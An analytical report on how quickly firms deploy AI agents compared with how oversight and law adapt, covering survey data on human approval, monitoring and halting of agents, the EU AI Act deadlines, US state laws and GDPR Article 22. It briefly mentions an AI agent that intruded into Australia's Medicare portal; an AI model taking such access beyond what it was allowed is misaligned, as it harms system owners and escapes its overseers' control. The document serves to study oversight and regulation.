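McKinsey found that the share of large firms (revenue above $1 billion) that had scaled AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller firms stayed at 22%. The 40% includes firms that have scaled agents in only one department. Across all respondents, no more than about 12% had scaled agents in any single business function. Tinkoff and colleagues did not ask whether anyone approves an agent's steps, so a company whose agent prepares refunds for a clerk counts the same as one whose agent sends the money.

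The share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This could be because firms are still reorganising, as in the productivity J-curve, or because AI brings most firms little benefit.

British adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. Four out of five financial firms used agents, mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out, but fewer than 10% used or planned to use them to approve customer outcomes, trade or start payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from 105 firms, so the 2% of firms whose agents had broad autonomy is probably about two firms.

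EY's respondents gave AI much more freedom, and 21% let agents initiate financial transactions. Regulators surveyed the British firms, which were all in finance, while EY, which sells advice on managing AI, surveyed leaders from many sectors. Some of them may also have answered yes to EY's question because of one narrow process. The range from 2% to 41% is too wide to establish how common it is to automate all four steps together, and neither survey asked the same question in an earlier edition, so they can't show how fast the practice is spreading.

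Restoring a checkpoint is harder once the people who could staff it have left, so the number of firms that have dismissed people because of AI also matters. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organisations use AI, 14% reported that it had reduced their workforce in the past year, less than half the share that had expected it to. The Census figure was 2% of firms. Most organisations therefore still seem to have time to restore checkpoints before they lose the people who could staff them.

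### Approval, monitoring and named responsibility

Human approval is the most common control that firms report. According to Medius (2026), which sells software to finance departments, 90% of finance professionals keep a threshold above which a person must approve an AI decision. But 46% said people understood the thresholds even though nobody had formally documented them. An auditor can't check an unwritten threshold, and a new employee may never learn of it.

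How useful human approval is as a check also depends on what the approver can see. HFS Research and the technology firm Altimetrik surveyed 505 senior executives at very large companies. Just over half named a human in the loop as their main way of governing AI, but only 18% could question the reasoning behind what they were approving. The rest are much like the insurance manager who sees only a name and a payment of £640.

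EY found that 65% of organisations could immediately halt an agent or cut off its access, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls such as clear limits on what an agent may decide, live monitoring and a record of its actions.

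These percentages are hard to compare because the surveys don't share definitions. EY reported that 99% of organisations had experienced a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year, while McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) found that about 8% had experienced an AI incident. EY also counted actions that a control had blocked before they did any harm, and it did not measure severity, so its figure could mean that agents are often dangerous or that safeguards often work.

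Firms often name someone as responsible without making clear who decides. In 2024, 84% of British financial firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without one. This doesn't prove naming an owner helps, since well-run organisations may be more likely both to name one and to score higher.

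Some agents have no owner. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, and only about a fifth had a procedure for retiring old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the numbers are rough. Small firms have even less structure. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses who use AI, about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of those using AI use agents, so fewer of them need a policy on agents.

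McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, so firms are improving their controls. But none of these surveys records both when a firm started using an agent and when it changed its approval rules, so they cannot be used to calculate an adaptation lag. The FCA did observe the order of events in tests with firms during 2026. Some had added governance only after deployment, and others had not adjusted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

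### The AI Act's moving deadlines

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on a few uses took effect six months later. Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, which include AI in listed fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

Companies were supposed to meet the duties for the listed fields from August 2026, and those for products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The amendment delaying the duties took effect in late July 2026, a few days before the first deadline. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for products.

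The table also includes two American state laws. For the rules on general AI models, it measures time from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and for the high-risk rules, from the Commission's proposal.

| Rules | Months to binding law | Months until duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses in listed fields | 39 | 79 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | 39 | 87 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 20 | 32 |
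| California's SB 53 | 34 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 37 | 49 |

A proposal is a late point to start counting from, because the Commission already had evidence of harm by then. If we count from February 2020, when the Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, the response lag for automated decisions on benefits is four and a half years. The compliance lag will add at least three years and four months. This is slow, but the equivalent response lags for mills, boilers and trains were 18 to 22 years.

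The EU regulated general-purpose models much sooner because its legislators were still debating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and could add a chapter to it. A general model can form the core of an agent that perceives, decides and acts, but this wide span did not slow the legislators down. Many of the high-risk systems still awaiting rules only produce a score. The number of parties involved fits the dates better than the span does, as it did for the audit trail of share trades. A handful of companies develop the largest models, while thousands of employers, banks and agencies use high-risk systems.

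Firms' use of AI kept growing while the EU legislated on it. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2021 and 20% in 2025. Few of these firms use it for anything high-risk, so only a few have gone without the promised rules for such uses.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. According to the report, AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of task they could finish kept tripling every year, it would grow about 35-fold in the 39 months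 that the AI Act took to become law.

This pace also affects the advice governments receive. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. Faster evidence would shorten the observation lag, but it would not have made the technical standards for the AI Act ready any sooner.

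### Two American states and an accord

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed specifically at the developers of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after establishing that it occurred.

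Both laws apply based on the developer's size and the computing power used to train a model, regardless of how many functions a system automates, so an insurer can remove all its adjusters without triggering either law. Their definitions of an incident also mainly cover death, injury and catastrophic risk. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal might not have met those definitions, and the reporting deadline would have been counted only from when OpenAI found the intrusion.

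On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. They signed it 70 days after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face, a much shorter delay than for any of the statutes. Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't end the response lag. Bengio and colleagues had already found that most risk management for general-purpose AI was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

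### Rules that depend on what a machine does

Some rules do apply only when a machine takes over a particular function. Three of the best known cover privacy, high-risk AI and weapons.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | A decision made solely by automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | A right to avoid such decisions, with exceptions | 2018, with a weaker version in 1995 |
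| Article 14 of the AI Act | A high-risk use | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Defense Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that can choose and attack a target after activation with no further human action | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and usually senior review before development and before use | 2012, revised in 2023 |

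Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software makes a decision by itself, not when it only advises a person who then decides. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly accepted by the person affected. If a car insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the driver can still demand that a person intervene, and can contest the result.

An organisation might try to escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk approve everything, but European privacy regulators say the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Another way out was to split prediction and decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's scores, and banks decided on the loans. SCHUFA could argue that it only made predictions, and the banks could argue that a person made the decision. In December 2023, five and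 a half years after the GDPR began to apply, the EU's Court of Justice mostly closed this loophole by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

Britain relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and keeps the stricter limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

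Article 14 of the AI Act goes further by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, ignore its output and stop it. But many students in the capsule experiment accepted the software's mistake even though they knew it could be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Ben Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. He concluded in 2022 that people generally can't perform the functions these policies give them. If he is right, a firm could formally comply with Article 14 without its supervisors catching many more errors.

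The Defense Directive is unusual because it requires extra review for weapons that combine two functions, choosing a target and attacking it. A system that only suggests targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, and neither is a missile that flies by itself to a target an officer has picked. The Pentagon wrote this rule in 2012, before such weapons were common, so it assigned authority in advance, as Britain did with driverless cars. But the Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

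### More law, or gaps between laws

In fields that regulators have singled out, automating more functions together tends to make more legal rules apply. The AI Act exempts many systems in the listed fields if they only prepare material for a person's assessment or perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts the documents in a benefits application might qualify. If the agency lets the same tool refuse the benefit, the tool loses the exemption and Article 22 of the GDPR also applies.

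Outside those fields, a system with a wide span may face few legal requirements. For insurance, the AI Act's list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A system that settles claims for dented car doors is not on the list, even with a span of four, but software that only ranks job applicants is. The EU chose the listed uses by how much harm each could do. That is reasonable for a single £640 claim, but it doesn't account for how one fault can affect every claim the system handles.

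These rules are poorly suited to long chains of actions. An insurer's agent might choose which photographs to request, which garage's price to trust and how long to wait before closing an unanswered claim. Together these choices determine what the driver receives, even if none of them counts on its own as a decision with serious effects on the driver. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight of agents has to cover the whole sequence of actions, delegated decisions and disclosures of data. A regulator or court can do little with records that don't show who controlled each part and when someone could have intervened.

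Requiring approval of every action would close this gap, but with serious drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that it becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It instead recommends checkpoints at defined points, with more where actions are risky or hard to reverse and fewer as an agent proves reliable. When agents pass work between organisations, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight of the whole chain. This is closer to a limit on span than on speed, and none of the three rules in the table includes it.

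All three would probably not have covered the agent in the Medicare portal. It made no decision about an individual, it was not a weapon, and the AI Act mostly exempts systems that a company is still testing. Laws against breaking into computers come closest to covering it, but they generally apply only if a person knew that the access was unauthorised.

### Whether existing law already covers AI

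Critics of new AI laws argue that these dates make institutions look slower than they are, because contract, liability, employment and financial law already applied when companies began using AI. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay it and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, 15 months after the wrong advice, and awarded him about C$812. The tribunal did not need an AI statute to reach its decision.

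British financial regulators have adopted this position as policy. In October 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI and wanted to make full use of the existing ones, Legal 500 reports. The FCA already holds senior managers personally responsible for the systems they run. It has also confirmed that firms' existing duty to report major incidents covers serious AI failures and near misses, which might have taken years to achieve by statute.

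Parliament's Treasury Committee was less satisfied. In *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*, Maddock-Jones reports that it found the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public to "potentially serious harm". She adds that firms had little practical clarity about what the rules required of them. A general duty can apply from the first day, but a firm may still not know whether one approval for every three hundred claims satisfies it.

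Older laws also don't cover everything. Rathi acknowledged that tools which give general financial information without a personal recommendation fall outside regulation. According to The Paypers, four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, but only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse if they act on such advice. Liu finds that existing rules do apply to robots. Machinery rules cover physical hazards and the AI Act covers defined risks, but none of the instruments he compares gives the public regular data on where robots are in use.

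The objection is correct about the response lag, which may be zero where an existing legal duty applies. Counting from a new statute would then overstate it by years. But the adaptation lag ends only when practice changes, and several of the worst failures, including Robodebt and Knight Capital's faulty router, happened under laws that already covered them. In those two cases, the delay came from finding the fault and making the organisation comply.

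Existing law works best when the injured person knows what happened and can afford to complain. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice. If the software undervalues a driver's claim by £60, the driver has no reason to suspect anything, and a lawyer would cost more than the loss. A revised EU directive on defective products explicitly includes software and will make it easier to sue suppliers over products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the driver's £60.
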